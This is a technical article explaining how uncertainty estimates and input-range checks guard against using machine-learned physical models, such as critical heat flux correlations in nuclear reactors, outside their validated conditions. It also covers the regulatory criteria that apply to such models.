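# Uncertainty estimates as a guard against using machine-learned physical models outside their verified regime

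## Learned physical models and the range in which they have been checked

A learned physical model represents a physical relation whose form or parameters engineers have fitted to data by machine learning. It predicts a quantity, such as the temperature of a wall, from conditions such as pressure and flow rate. Engineers build such models where theory alone gives no usable answer, or where a simulation is too slow to run thousands of times. The models are often very accurate under conditions like those in the data. They also return predictions under other conditions, but a prediction alone does not show whether anyone has checked the model against measurements there. One proposed guard is an uncertainty estimate, a range that accompanies each prediction. If the range widens where the model has no supporting data, the user can turn to a slower simulation, an older formula or a test. Whether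 it widens there depends on which kinds of error it accounts for.

### The boiling limit in a reactor

Boiling in nuclear reactors is a useful example because engineers have relied on fitted formulas there for decades and regulators have examined those formulas closely. Boiling water cools a hot surface very effectively until the heat flow per unit of area reaches the critical heat flux. At that point, boiling stops cooling the surface effectively and the surface temperature jumps. In a reactor, the surface is the cladding, the metal tube that encloses the fuel pellets. The pellets keep producing heat even when the water removes less of it, so the cladding gets hotter until less effective forms of heat transfer can carry the same heat flow. By then, the cladding may have weakened or melted.

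*Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, a draft manual by Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in March 2019, describes two ways of reaching the limit. One is departure from nucleate boiling, which can occur in pressurised-water reactors, where the coolant stays mostly liquid. Bubbles normally form at spots on the cladding, grow and break away, and cooler liquid takes their place. At a high enough heat flux, the liquid no longer reaches the surface, probably because bubbles crowd it out, though nobody fully understands the ultimate cause. Heat must then cross a layer of vapour, and the fuel can fail very quickly.

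Boiling-water reactors face dryout instead. Their coolant is mostly vapour carrying droplets, with a thin film of liquid on the cladding. Evaporation thins the film and the passing vapour strips droplets from it, while other droplets land and replenish it. Once the film has gone, vapour and droplets still provide some cooling, so the temperature usually rises less sharply, but fuel left in dryout eventually fails.

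Physics can suggest the shape of a formula for this limit, but the coefficients have to come from experiments. Engineers raise the power in a test section until its thermocouples register a sudden temperature rise, usually 11 to 28 °C in under a second, and fit the formula to many such points. Kaizer and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such a model outside the range of its validation data, however much physics informed it.

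Two widely accepted formulas of this sort are the Biasi and Bowring correlations. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, worked out the range in which both apply: tubes 3 to 37.5 mm wide and 0.2 to 3.7 m long, pressures of 0.27 to 14 megapascals, and flows of 136 to 6,000 kg per square metre per second. On dryout measurements inside that range, each formula had an average error of about 7%. Nearly one point in five was off by more than 10%, and the largest errors were 172% for Biasi and 626% for Bowring. So staying within the stated range does not guarantee accuracy at every point.

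### Four kinds of learned model

The most direct kind of learned physical model is a regression fitted to experiments. The main public collection of critical heat flux data holds nearly 25,000 measurements from 59 experiments on uniformly heated vertical tubes. A neural network trained on it predicts critical heat flux from the tube's diameter and heated length, the pressure, the flow, and how far below boiling the incoming water is. The network contains no physics beyond what is in the measurements. An international benchmark now compares models of this kind.

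A learned correction keeps the older formula and adds to it. Furlong and colleagues compute the Biasi or Bowring estimate for each experiment, subtract it from the measured value, and train a network to predict that leftover error from the same inputs. The final prediction is the formula's estimate plus the predicted error. The formula supplies most of the prediction, which helps when data are scarce. In an earlier study that they cite, a plain network trained on only nine points had a relative error of 48%, while both corrected formulas stayed below 6.4%.

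An equation discovery algorithm searches combinations of mathematical terms for a short equation that fits the data. For a pendulum, the true law makes the angular acceleration proportional to the sine of the angle. But if the recorded swings never exceed 5 degrees, an equation that uses the angle itself fits almost perfectly, because the angle and its sine differ by at most about 0.1% in that range. At 90 degrees, the simpler equation overstates the acceleration by 57%. An engineer can read such an equation and criticise it more easily than a neural network, but it may still fail outside the range of the data.

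The fourth kind, the neural surrogate, stands in for a slower numerical simulation. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, discuss one for glaciers, a network that takes in the thickness of the ice and its friction with the ground and returns the speed of the ice. Its training data came from a simulation that used a simplified form of the equations for flowing ice. The surrogate can therefore be wrong either because it fails to reproduce the simulation or because it reproduces the simulation's own errors about the glacier.

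### Verification, validation and the verified regime

Engineers call the checks against those two failures verification and validation. Verification means checking that the computation solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that those equations suit the physical system and the purpose at hand. Verification of a conventional simulation can be quite strict, because the engineer can refine the computational grid and check that the error falls at the rate theory predicts. Neural networks generally have no such known rate, so Jakeman and colleagues recommend substitutes, such as training on artificial data with a known answer, then repeating the training with different samples and random starting points and reporting how much the error varies.

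Validation needs independent observations that the developers did not use for training or calibration. It is easy to confuse with cross-validation, the routine machine-learning practice of holding back part of the data and testing the model on it. Cross-validation estimates accuracy under conditions like those in the training data, so it cannot show whether the model is good enough for a task under different conditions.

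The verified regime is the range of conditions in which people have compared a model's predictions with measurements or trusted simulations and found them accurate enough. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) separates a "domain of verification", the inputs for which the computed solution is correct, from a "domain of validation", the inputs for which the model's responses compare favourably with the real system, a similar system or a more detailed simulation. Despite its name, the verified regime corresponds to the domain of validation.

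Deciding that a model is accurate enough throughout a regime takes a good deal of judgement, because tests only sample the regime. Kaizer (2015) deliberately placed a region of unsafe predictions inside the application range of a critical heat flux model. The usual assessment methods did not detect the region, but a method he proposed, which examines several input variables together, did detect it.

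### Trained here, tested there, used somewhere else

Three ranges of conditions matter for any learned model: those in its training data, those in which someone has tested its accuracy (the verified regime), and those in which people will use it. In the glacier example, the three differ widely. The training data come from simulations, which can cover states of the ice that nobody has measured. For validation, Jakeman and colleagues propose checking predictions of how fast the glacier's grounding line, where the ice begins to float, moved over the last decade. The intended use is to forecast the glacier's mass in 2100, under a climate that neither set of data contains.

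In practice, the training range and the tested range are hard to tell apart because one data set often supplies both. Nuclear regulators have most commonly accepted a split that uses 70 or 80% of the measurements to train the model and the rest to test it. Held-out points are useful, since Kaizer and colleagues estimate that testing on the training data increases uncertainty by 2 to 3%, even for well-made models. But a random split draws both parts from the same experiments, so the tested range nearly coincides with the training range, and a good score does not show how the model would perform for a longer tube or a higher pressure.

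A program will usually run over a far wider range than anyone has tested, so a run that finishes without an error message is not evidence that its results are valid. NASA defines a model's limits as the outermost bounds, beyond which the model does not function correctly. It notes that a model within its limits can still extrapolate outside its validated domain, that is, make predictions for conditions the data do not cover.

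### Leaving the regime by accident

A model can end up outside its verified regime through ordinary use. A design optimiser, for example, is a program that searches for the shape with the best predicted performance. This search can lead to shapes that score highly only because the model is wrong about them. The effects of ageing equipment are harder to notice. If deposits build up on a heated surface, the relation between pressure, flow and the boiling limit can change even though pressure and flow read exactly as they did when the model was new, so a check on the inputs would miss the change.

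Problems can also arise when a model passes to a new user. Developers tend to know where their data end, but Kaizer and colleagues describe how a new user could wonder why the model makes very strange predictions in certain regions, perhaps even a negative heat flux. Reusing a model in another plant can involve a different fuel geometry, or just different software. Many critical heat flux models take as inputs local flow conditions that no instrument measures, so a separate computer code must calculate them. A different code calculates somewhat different values, so using the model with that code requires complete re-validation, even if the model's formula is unchanged.

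The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is an example, though it involved a fitted formula that predates modern machine learning. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates heat-shield tiles. Tests had validated it for projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, and the foam measured about 1,200. The engineer who ran Crater was formally trained but had used it only twice before. He had reservations about applying it to this foam but did not consult the more experienced engineers at another site who had handled such analyses until then.

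Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. The team discounted this prediction, partly because the formula left out the tile's denser lower layer, and partly because Crater had overstated the damage in tests with small projectiles. The second reason assumed that a bias found inside the verified regime would also apply to an object 400 times too large for it, where the Board said Crater's "precision is unknown". An error bar computed from the small-projectile tests would have supported the team's reasoning.

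Crater predicted damage to the tiles, but the foam had in fact hit the wing's leading edge, which is made of another material. For the leading edge, the analysts used a similar formula calibrated with ice. It indicated penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, but they argued that 21 degrees would still be safe because foam is less dense than ice. One aim of NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2008), which grew out of the agency's review after the accident, was to prevent users from entering out-of-bounds parameters.

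### What an error bar contains

A prediction interval, or "error bar" here, is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. Intervals are calibrated if the coverage matches the stated probability, so that about 95 in 100 true values fall inside 95% intervals. Because coverage is an average over all test points, calibrated intervals can still fail under one operating condition. For example, a test set might have 950 points from normal operation and 50 from very low flow. If the intervals contain every true value from normal operation and none from very low flow, coverage is exactly 95%.

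The width of an interval reflects two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is scatter in the outcome that more data would not remove, given the model's inputs. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the right model, and relevant data could reduce it. The inputs matter because, as Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) explain in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, a richer model can often account for what a simpler one treats as noise. If two boiling tests at the same pressure and flow disagree because one tube is rougher, the difference is aleatoric for a model that ignores roughness, but a model that takes measured roughness as an input can learn it.

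The law of total variance splits the spread of a prediction accordingly:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_{\theta \mid D}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big)$$

Here y is the unknown outcome, x the conditions, D the training data and θ the model's parameters. The data do not fix θ exactly, so several values remain plausible, some more than others. The left side is the total variance of the outcome. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which is the average of the variances predicted under each plausible value of θ. The second term is the epistemic part, which is the variance of the mean predictions across those values.

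Suppose three settings are equally plausible and predict critical heat fluxes of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.4 megawatts per square metre, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The aleatoric variance is 0.2², or 0.04. The three means vary around 3.1 with a variance of about 0.047. The total variance is about 0.087, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.29. An engineer who used only the aleatoric term would therefore understate the standard deviation by about a third.

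The second term, the epistemic one, compares only the settings that the chosen family of models allows, so it can be small even when every model in the family is wrong. In the pendulum example, suppose every candidate makes acceleration proportional to the angle. Small swings determine the constant of proportionality very precisely, so at 90 degrees the plausible candidates agree closely and the epistemic term is tiny, even though they all overestimate the acceleration by 57%.

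Haußmann and colleagues distinguish four sources of epistemic uncertainty. The first is training randomness: the same data can yield different networks from different random starting points. Better optimisation or averaging over several networks reduces it. The second is limited data, which leave the parameters loosely determined. This is the source that more measurements from the old regime reduce. The third is model-form error, which remains even with unlimited data because no setting of the parameters reproduces the true relation. Only a different or broader family of models helps. The fourth is a change in conditions, which statisticians call distribution shift. More data from the old regime do not remove this uncertainty either. Reducing it requires data from the new conditions, recalibration or physical knowledge of what has changed.

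In practice, the sources of uncertainty are hard to separate. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, use a slightly different list of sources, which adds noise in the data, and say that engineers can usually quantify only the combined effect. They also give an example of the desired behaviour, in which the error band of a Gaussian process (a statistical model that returns a variance with every prediction) widens quickly beyond the last data point. Haußmann and colleagues are more cautious about relying on this in general, because most methods are calibrated only for new cases from the same distribution as the old ones, and whether the reported uncertainty grows when conditions change depends on the method.

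## How safety limits depend on a model's error

In a reactor, engineers use the estimated spread of a boiling model's errors to help decide how much power the fuel may produce. If they underestimate the spread, the reactor can run closer to the boiling limit than intended. If they overestimate it, the plant produces less power than it safely could.

To set such a limit, an engineer has to know how often errors of each size occur, not just the average error. Suppose two models each have an average error of about 5%. The first model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6%. The second model is off by only 2.5% in nine cases out of ten, but in the tenth the surface reaches the boiling limit at 75% of the predicted heat flux. An engineer who keeps the heat flux at 90% of the prediction would exceed the true limit in about 5% of cases with the first model and 10% with the second.

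### The ratio to the boiling limit

For a pressurised-water reactor, engineers simulate the core in normal operation and during upsets that they expect at some point in the plant's life, such as the loss of a pump. At each location they divide the critical heat flux that the model predicts by the heat flux at the fuel's surface. The result is the departure from nucleate boiling ratio, or DNBR:

$$\text{DNBR} = \frac{\text{predicted critical heat flux}}{\text{actual heat flux}}$$

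If the model predicts a boiling limit of 3.0 megawatts per square metre and the actual heat flux is 2.0, the ratio is 1.5. With a perfect model, any ratio above 1 would mean the fuel was below the limit. Real models make errors, so the lowest acceptable ratio has to exceed 1 by a margin that depends on those errors.

Engineers measure the errors by testing bundles of heated rods, but they have to choose which prediction to compare with the measurement. In an example from Kaizer and colleagues, a simulation of a 25-rod bundle 3.65 m tall divides the water into 36 channels and 48 heights, giving 1,728 predictions of critical heat flux, while the experiment gives one measured value. Engineers usually use the prediction at the location with the smallest DNBR, rather than at the spot where the temperature first jumped, because nobody analysing a reactor knows in advance where boiling will fail.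 The comparison then reflects errors from the whole calculation, including the code that supplies the local flow conditions.

Some learned models are trained on the public data from single heated tubes. An engineer cannot tell from a network's test error on those tubes how large its error will be in a reactor simulation, where its inputs are calculated flow conditions between fuel rods.

Each test yields a ratio of measured to predicted heat flux. A ratio below 1 is on the dangerous side, because boiling failed at a lower heat flux than the model predicted.

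### The 95/95 rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* for a method from the reactor developer NuScale includes the usual US criterion for pressurised-water reactors. Under this criterion, there should be a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, that the hottest fuel rod does not reach the boiling limit in normal operation or an expected upset.

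The first figure accounts for the scatter of the model's errors: the limit has to be high enough for 95% of cases. The second accounts for the limited number of tests. The engineer wants the 5th percentile of the measured-to-predicted ratio, the value that only 5% of cases fall below, but has to estimate it from a sample. A sample that happens to include too few low ratios would make the model look better than it is, so the engineer uses a procedure that gives a value at or below the true 5th percentile in 95% of samples.

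When the ratios follow a normal distribution, Kaizer and colleagues give the calculation as

$$l_{95/95} = \mu - k\sigma, \qquad \text{DNBR limit} = \frac{1}{l_{95/95}} + b$$

where μ is the mean of the measured-to-predicted ratios, σ is their standard deviation, and k is a factor from published statistical tables that gets smaller as the number of tests grows. The last term, b, is a small extra allowance, often just the result of rounding up, as when 1.2301 becomes 1.24.

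Take a constructed example in which the mean ratio is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.06. With a very large sample, k is 1.645. The lower value is then 1 − 1.645 × 0.06, or about 0.90, and the limit is 1/0.90, or about 1.11. Smaller samples with the same mean and standard deviation lead to higher limits:

| Number of tests | k | DNBR limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.91 | 1.21 |
| 30 | 2.22 | 1.15 |
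| 100 | 1.93 | 1.13 |
| Very large | 1.645 | 1.11 |

If the ratios are not normally distributed, engineers can use a method that the statistician Samuel Wilks developed in the 1940s. In its simplest form, they run 59 independent tests and take the lowest ratio. Each ratio has a 95% chance of lying above the true 5th percentile, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95 to the power 59, or just under 5%. The lowest ratio therefore has just over a 95% chance of being at or below the true 5th percentile, as the rule requires.

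Both methods assume that the errors found in testing are representative of the errors the model will make in use, so neither protects against a change in conditions. The 95% confidence accounts only for the limited number of tests, so further tests under the old conditions reduce k and lower the limit even if the model performs badly under the new conditions.

For boiling-water reactors, the usual criterion is instead that at least 99.9% of the fuel rods must avoid the boiling limit. Engineers use the model's standard deviation in a calculation for the whole core, so the resulting limit also depends on the core's design.

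### When the errors change

Suppose the plant in the example operates exactly at its limit of 1.11, so its actual heat flux is 90% of the predicted critical value. If the model's errors resemble those in the tests, the true critical flux is lower than the actual flux in 5% of cases.

If conditions move outside the verified regime and the standard deviation there is 0.15, the share of cases beyond the boiling limit rises to about 26%, even though the model is still right on average. If instead the standard deviation stays at 0.06 but the model starts to overpredict, so that the mean ratio drops to 0.90, the share rises to about 51%. The calculated DNBR is 1.11 in both cases, the same as inside the verified regime, so it can't be used to detect either change.

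| Errors in actual use | Share beyond the boiling limit at a DNBR of 1.11 | DNBR limit that would restore 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1.00, standard deviation 0.06 | 5% | 1.11 |
| Mean 1.00, standard deviation 0.15 | 26% | 1.33 |
| Mean 0.90, standard deviation 0.06 | 51% | 1.25 |

If the old limit is kept, overprediction does more harm than a larger spread of errors. But a larger spread requires a bigger correction to the limit, because the worst errors are further from the mean. An engineer who knew only that the model had become less reliable could not tell which limit to adopt.

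The 5% applies to a rod exactly at the limit, and most rods stay well away from it, so it is not the share of reactors that damage their fuel. Regulators also use passing the critical heat flux as a stand-in for damage, which is conservative because it does not always damage the cladding. But the safety analysis relies on that margin, and in the example a change in the errors removes much of it.

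Errors can also differ between groups of tests inside the verified regime. Kaizer and colleagues recommend that engineers check at least whether the errors depend on how the heating varies along the rod and, for pressurised-water reactors, on the type of channel between the rods. If the errors are worse in one group than in the others, that group should set the limit. But an engineer who runs 14 separate statistical tests for such differences, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a better than even chance of finding at least one difference that does not exist.

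### Best estimate plus uncertainty

The boiling model is only one source of error in a safety analysis. Analysts can deal with the others by assuming an unfavourable value for every uncertain quantity. This is simple, but the assumptions can together describe a situation that would almost never occur. The alternative, called "best estimate plus uncertainty", is to calculate the most realistic result, work out how uncertain it is, and compare the unfavourable end of that range with the safety limit. Wu and colleagues trace this method's adoption in nuclear engineering to the late 1980s, and the NRC accepts it.

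Engineers usually start by assigning a probability distribution to each uncertain input, such as a material property or a coefficient in a flow formula. They then run the simulation many times with values drawn from those distributions to see how much the input uncertainty makes the output vary. The distributions have often come from expert opinion, though a newer approach works backwards from measurements to infer them. Engineers also have to allow for errors that no choice of inputs would reveal, such as missing physics or a computational grid that is too coarse.

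Learned models are attractive here because a fast surrogate makes thousands of runs practical. But the total uncertainty must then include the surrogate's own error bar, and if that bar is too narrow, the whole analysis will look more certain than it is.

The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, for a pressurised-water reactor from Westinghouse, describes this kind of combination for the boiling limit. The designers treat uncertainties in plant conditions, nuclear behaviour, fuel manufacture, computer codes and the boiling formula statistically, and derive one 95/95 limit from them. Suppose that uncertainty in plant conditions adds an independent spread of 0.05 to the model's 0.06. The combined spread is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.078, which gives a limit of about 1.15. Setting a separate limit for each source and multiplying the two would give 1.21.

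A safety limit can also need an allowance for the computational grid. When the NRC staff reviewed the NuScale method, they found that simulations with similar grid spacings along the fuel gave slightly different results, and decided that this required a 1% uncertainty. NuScale then sampled conditions across the method's range and found that its chosen spacing always gave results about 1% more conservative than an alternative spacing did, so the staff did not require a further allowance. The staff also noted that an accurate boiling model is not enough to meet the criterion, because some of the uncertainties are unrelated to the model.

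### What a wide error bar costs

Overestimating a model's error makes the limit safer but reduces the permitted heat flux. In the constructed example, an engineer worried about unfamiliar conditions could assume a standard deviation of 0.15 everywhere, which raises the limit from 1.11 to 1.33. In the verified regime, where the true standard deviation is still 0.06, the share of cases beyond the boiling limit would fall from 5% to about 1 in 50,000. But the permitted heat flux would also fall by 16% in this regime, where the plant operates nearly all the time.

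Real limits differ in a similar way. The NRC reviewed a formula called XNB, which the fuel maker Exxon Nuclear had tested on 714 data points. Exxon Nuclear proposed a limit of 1.17 for it. The limit for W-3, the older formula the company was using, was 1.30. If both formulas predicted the same critical heat flux at some location, the lower limit would allow 11% more heat there. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to want narrow error bars, which gives regulators a reason to check them.

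A more targeted solution is to add a penalty only where the data are sparse. Kaizer and colleagues describe this for regions that a plant may actually enter, because it leaves predictions elsewhere unchanged. They consider any penalty above 1% undesirable. These penalties usually rest on engineering judgement, though, with little to justify one value over another. A learned model would improve on this if its error bar widened by the right amount in those regions.

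### What the rules require

Most of the numbers above come from guidance. The binding US regulation, General Design Criterion 10, requires designers to leave "appropriate margin" so that the fuel stays within specified limits during normal operation and expected upsets. The 95% figure comes from the Standard Review Plan, which NRC staff use to assess applications, and does not appear in the regulation. A draft revision, the *Standard Review Plan* (1996), states that compliance with such plans is not required. An applicant may use another method but has to identify and explain the differences. In practice the guidance still has considerable force, because the safety limit from an approved analysis normally goes into the plant's technical specifications, which the operator must follow.

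A second regulation covers emergency cooling after a loss-of-coolant accident, such as a broken pipe. According to an NRC guide on realistic calculations, anyone who uses a realistic model for this purpose must quantify its uncertainty and show a high probability that the results stay within the limits. A third regulation requires a quality assurance programme that covers safety analyses, including the boiling model.

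The US has no separate binding rules for learned physical models in reactors. In October 2024 the NRC published a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. The review found the existing framework generally sufficient for AI, though clarification or further guidance might help in some areas. This was still the position on the NRC's website in November 2026. A neural network that predicts critical heat flux would therefore have to meet the same requirements as a conventional formula, and its developer would have to work out how to show that it does.

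### What reviewers ask about a model's range

The manual by Kaizer and colleagues is the most detailed account of what nuclear reviewers look for. It sets out what NRC staff have learned from 40 years of reviews. It creates no new requirements, and the NRC's website lists it as a draft for comment. Kaizer and colleagues divide trust in a boiling model into three questions: whether the experiments were appropriate, whether the developers built the model logically, and whether they measured its error well enough. For each part of the answer, they describe several levels of evidence and say which level the staff have usually accepted.

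Reviewers expect the developer to state the lowest and highest permitted value of each model input and to know which combinations of inputs the plant will reach. They usually want to see the test data plotted for every pair of inputs (ten plots for a model with five inputs), because looking at one input at a time can hide a gap. For instance, the data may include high pressures and low flows but no test that combined them. If the plant may enter a region with few data, the developer has to justify using the model there, for example by showing that its predictions are conservative. Reviewers also generally expect the computer code to report an error, or stop, when an input is outside the stated limits.

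Nobody has set a precise minimum for data density, so reviewers compare a new model's data density with that of models they have already approved. They have also long accepted models fitted to data from steady conditions for use in upsets, where power and flow change over time, because experience with conventional formulas has shown that the predictions are accurate or err on the safe side. A more flexible learned model could fit the same steady data equally well but give different predictions in an upset, so its developer would have good reason to test it on changing conditions.

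Reviewers now check more thoroughly for hidden regions where a model is less accurate. They used to accept plots of the error against one input at a time, but recent reviews have also applied Kaizer's 2015 method, which can examine up to three inputs together. The method has revealed several regions where models overpredicted by more than their stated uncertainty, and these regions needed further analysis or testing.

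The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators have also set out shared principles for AI more generally in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), though they state that these are neither requirements nor guidance. They suggest classifying an AI system by how serious its failure would be and how independently it acts. If a learned boiling model that helps engineers design a safety system failed, the consequences would be serious, but people would have time to check its results, so the regulators would want that checking to be robust. If the same model ran inside an automatic control system, there might be no time for checks, so either the model would have to work properly or a more robust system would have to limit the damage. The regulators also favour the simplest technology suited to a task, so a developer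 would have to show that a neural network offers something a fitted formula does not.

The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), brought regulators, plant operators and technologists together to examine a mock safety case for an AI system that detects anomalies in plant data, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). The participants proposed tight boundaries to keep such a system within the conditions it was trained on. They also recommended a group to develop technical guidance on topics including safety envelopes, uncertainty standards and validation protocols, which suggests that they found the existing guidance on these points inadequate. The agency also runs the international benchmark on critical heat flux. Its first phase, on prediction, drew 47 submissions from 30 institutions,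 and Wu and colleagues report that uncertainty estimates are to be a major task in the second.

Outside nuclear engineering, Jakeman and colleagues offer 16 non-binding recommendations for learned models of physical systems. They advise developers to specify the conditions under which they verify, calibrate, validate and apply a model, and to consider how those conditions differ. They also advise developers to agree with the people who will use the predictions on how much uncertainty is acceptable. Predictions of sea-level rise from melting ice might need a precision of 1% of the mean prediction, while an aerospace design might need much greater precision.

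Jakeman and colleagues argue that passing a validation test is not enough, because the tests may not represent the conditions of use. They want developers to estimate every source of uncertainty and carry it through to the final prediction, and they warn that the single error figure from a method such as a Gaussian process is typically insufficient. They acknowledge that researchers have made some progress in estimating extrapolation error for hybrid models, which embed a less reliable component in trusted physical equations, but still have no reliable way to estimate model-form error for models learned entirely from data. In the DNBR example, model-form error could lower the mean ratio to 0.90 without widening the error bar.

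The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a subcommittee, VVUQ 70, that works on standards for the verification, validation and uncertainty of machine learning. *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* (2025), by its chair, Joshua Kaizer of the NRC, reports that the subcommittee had turned to writing a framework for judging whether a learned model deserves trust. Kaizer proposes one that covers only models that predict physical values. He starts from statements that must be true of any credible model and asks whether a developer can reasonably demonstrate each one. Part of his reason for starting from first principles is that most existing frameworks rely on past experience and expert judgement, which may not help reviewers recognise a kind of error they have never met. The same framework would apply to physics-based models, which he treats as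 data-driven models about which engineers know more than the data show.

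## Checking whether an input lies inside the verified regime

Before looking at any error bar, an engineer can compare a new input with the conditions under which a model was tested. The comparison needs only the input and a record of those conditions, so it takes little compute and works with any kind of model. Ideally the record covers the verified regime, but most software uses the training data instead.

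### Limits on each input

The simplest check, which nuclear reviewers already expect, is a warning when any input falls outside its lowest and highest values. It can fail when inputs vary together, as they often do in experiments. Suppose, as a constructed example, that engineers ran nine boiling tests and raised the pressure and the flow together:

| Pressure (MPa) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
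|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass flux (kg/m²s) | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,750 | 2,750 | 3,000 | 3,750 | 3,750 | 4,250 | 5,250 |

A safety analysis now needs a prediction at 11 megapascals and 1,500 kg/m²s. Both values are within their limits, and each is about 1.1 standard deviations from its average. But the one test at 11 megapascals had a flow of 4,250 kg/m²s, and flows near 1,500 occurred only at pressures of 4 to 6 megapascals, so the model's data include no tests that combine high pressure with low flow.

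A plot makes a gap obvious when there are two inputs, but with five, a gap that involves three inputs at once may not appear even in the ten pairwise plots that reviewers ask for.

### The convex hull

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that encloses the data. On a flat plot, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A new point x lies inside it if x is a weighted average of the data points:

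$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

A computer can search for suitable weights λ without constructing the hull. In the example, the hull at 11 megapascals covers only flows from 4,250 to 4,750, so the new point is well outside it.

Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied this check to the public boiling data in *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*. The 2,458 points they had set aside at random for testing were all within the training data's limits for each input taken separately, but 66 were outside the hull. Another set of data, from a British series of dryout experiments, was entirely inside the hull.

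An input can lie inside the convex hull of the training data and still be far from any data point. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of data points arranged in a circle, whose hull includes the empty middle.

With many inputs the hull has the opposite problem, and almost every new point falls outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about

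$$N = \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

data points. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion. They also measured the effect on a million training images, which a trained network had converted into lists of numerical features. Using 10 of those features, 90% of new images fell inside the hull. The share dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

Image classifiers work well even on inputs outside the convex hull of their training data, so Balestriero and colleagues argue that lying outside the hull does not by itself imply poor accuracy. Checking whether an input lies inside the hull is still usable for a boiling model with five inputs, but it would flag nearly every input to a surrogate that takes in a car body described by hundreds of numbers.

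### Distance from the centre of the data

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average of the data, allowing for how the inputs vary together:

$$D_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the vector of average inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. In the example, the new point has a distance of about 12, while none of the nine tests has a distance above 1.8. A point at the same pressure with a flow of 4,500 would have a distance of 1.1.

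*Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of slag-based binders, used this distance to discard artificial ingredient combinations that met each individual limit but were far from the experiments. It treats the cutoff as a rule of thumb, not a formal boundary.

The distance suits data that form a roughly elliptical cloud. If the data form a circle, the empty centre has a distance of zero, the best possible score. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) describes further problems with a screen for a surrogate that predicts how a reactor accident unfolds. The screen averages the distance between the surrogate's predicted states and its training states over the whole accident. It can miss a wrong prediction that stays close to the training states throughout,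 and the average can hide a brief departure from them.

Leverage is the version of this distance that comes from linear regression:

$$h(x) = \tilde{x}^{T}(X^{T}X)^{-1}\tilde{x} = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{D_M(x)^2}{n-1}$$

Each row of X contains a 1 followed by the inputs for one of the n data points, and x̃ is the corresponding row for the new point. In the example, the new point has a leverage of about 18, compared with at most 0.5 for the nine tests. Simulations of atoms use a related quantity as an extrapolation grade.

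The variance of the fitted value is the leverage, h, times the variance of the scatter, so the standard error at the new point is about 4.3 times the scatter's standard deviation. But leverage does not account for model-form error, and it changes if the engineer adds a squared term to the formula.

### Local data density

An engineer can find holes in the data by measuring an input's distance to the nearest data points instead of to the centre. The usual method rescales every input to a standard deviation of 1, then takes the distance to the nearest point or the average distance to the nearest few. In the example, the new point is 1.54 from its nearest neighbour, while every test is within 0.81 of its own.

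A distance check needs a threshold beyond which an input counts as outside the verified regime. *Uncertainty-guided active learning for surrogate prediction of stream-finishing wear fields* (2026), on a process that smooths parts in a stream of abrasive, set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances within its own set of candidate inputs, so about 5% of those inputs exceed it by construction. NVIDIA's *Guardrails*, the documentation for a set of checks on engineering surrogates, describes a threshold of 1.5 times the 99th percentile. It advises users to raise the multiplier if validation data trigger warnings and lower it if inputs known to be unfamiliar pass. The software issues a warning but does not stop the prediction.

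Kernel density estimation also takes account of how many points are nearby. It places a small bump K on each of the n data points and adds the bumps together:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{n\,b^{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{b}\right)$$

The bandwidth b sets the width of each bump, and d is the number of input variables. A point near one isolated test has a lower density than a point near fifty, even if the nearest test is equally close.

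Schultz and colleagues tested this on four materials datasets and one artificial dataset, using several types of model. Points with a low density of nearby training data generally had larger errors, and the models' error bars were also less reliable there. An engineer who relies on the error bar alone could therefore be misled where errors tend to be larger.

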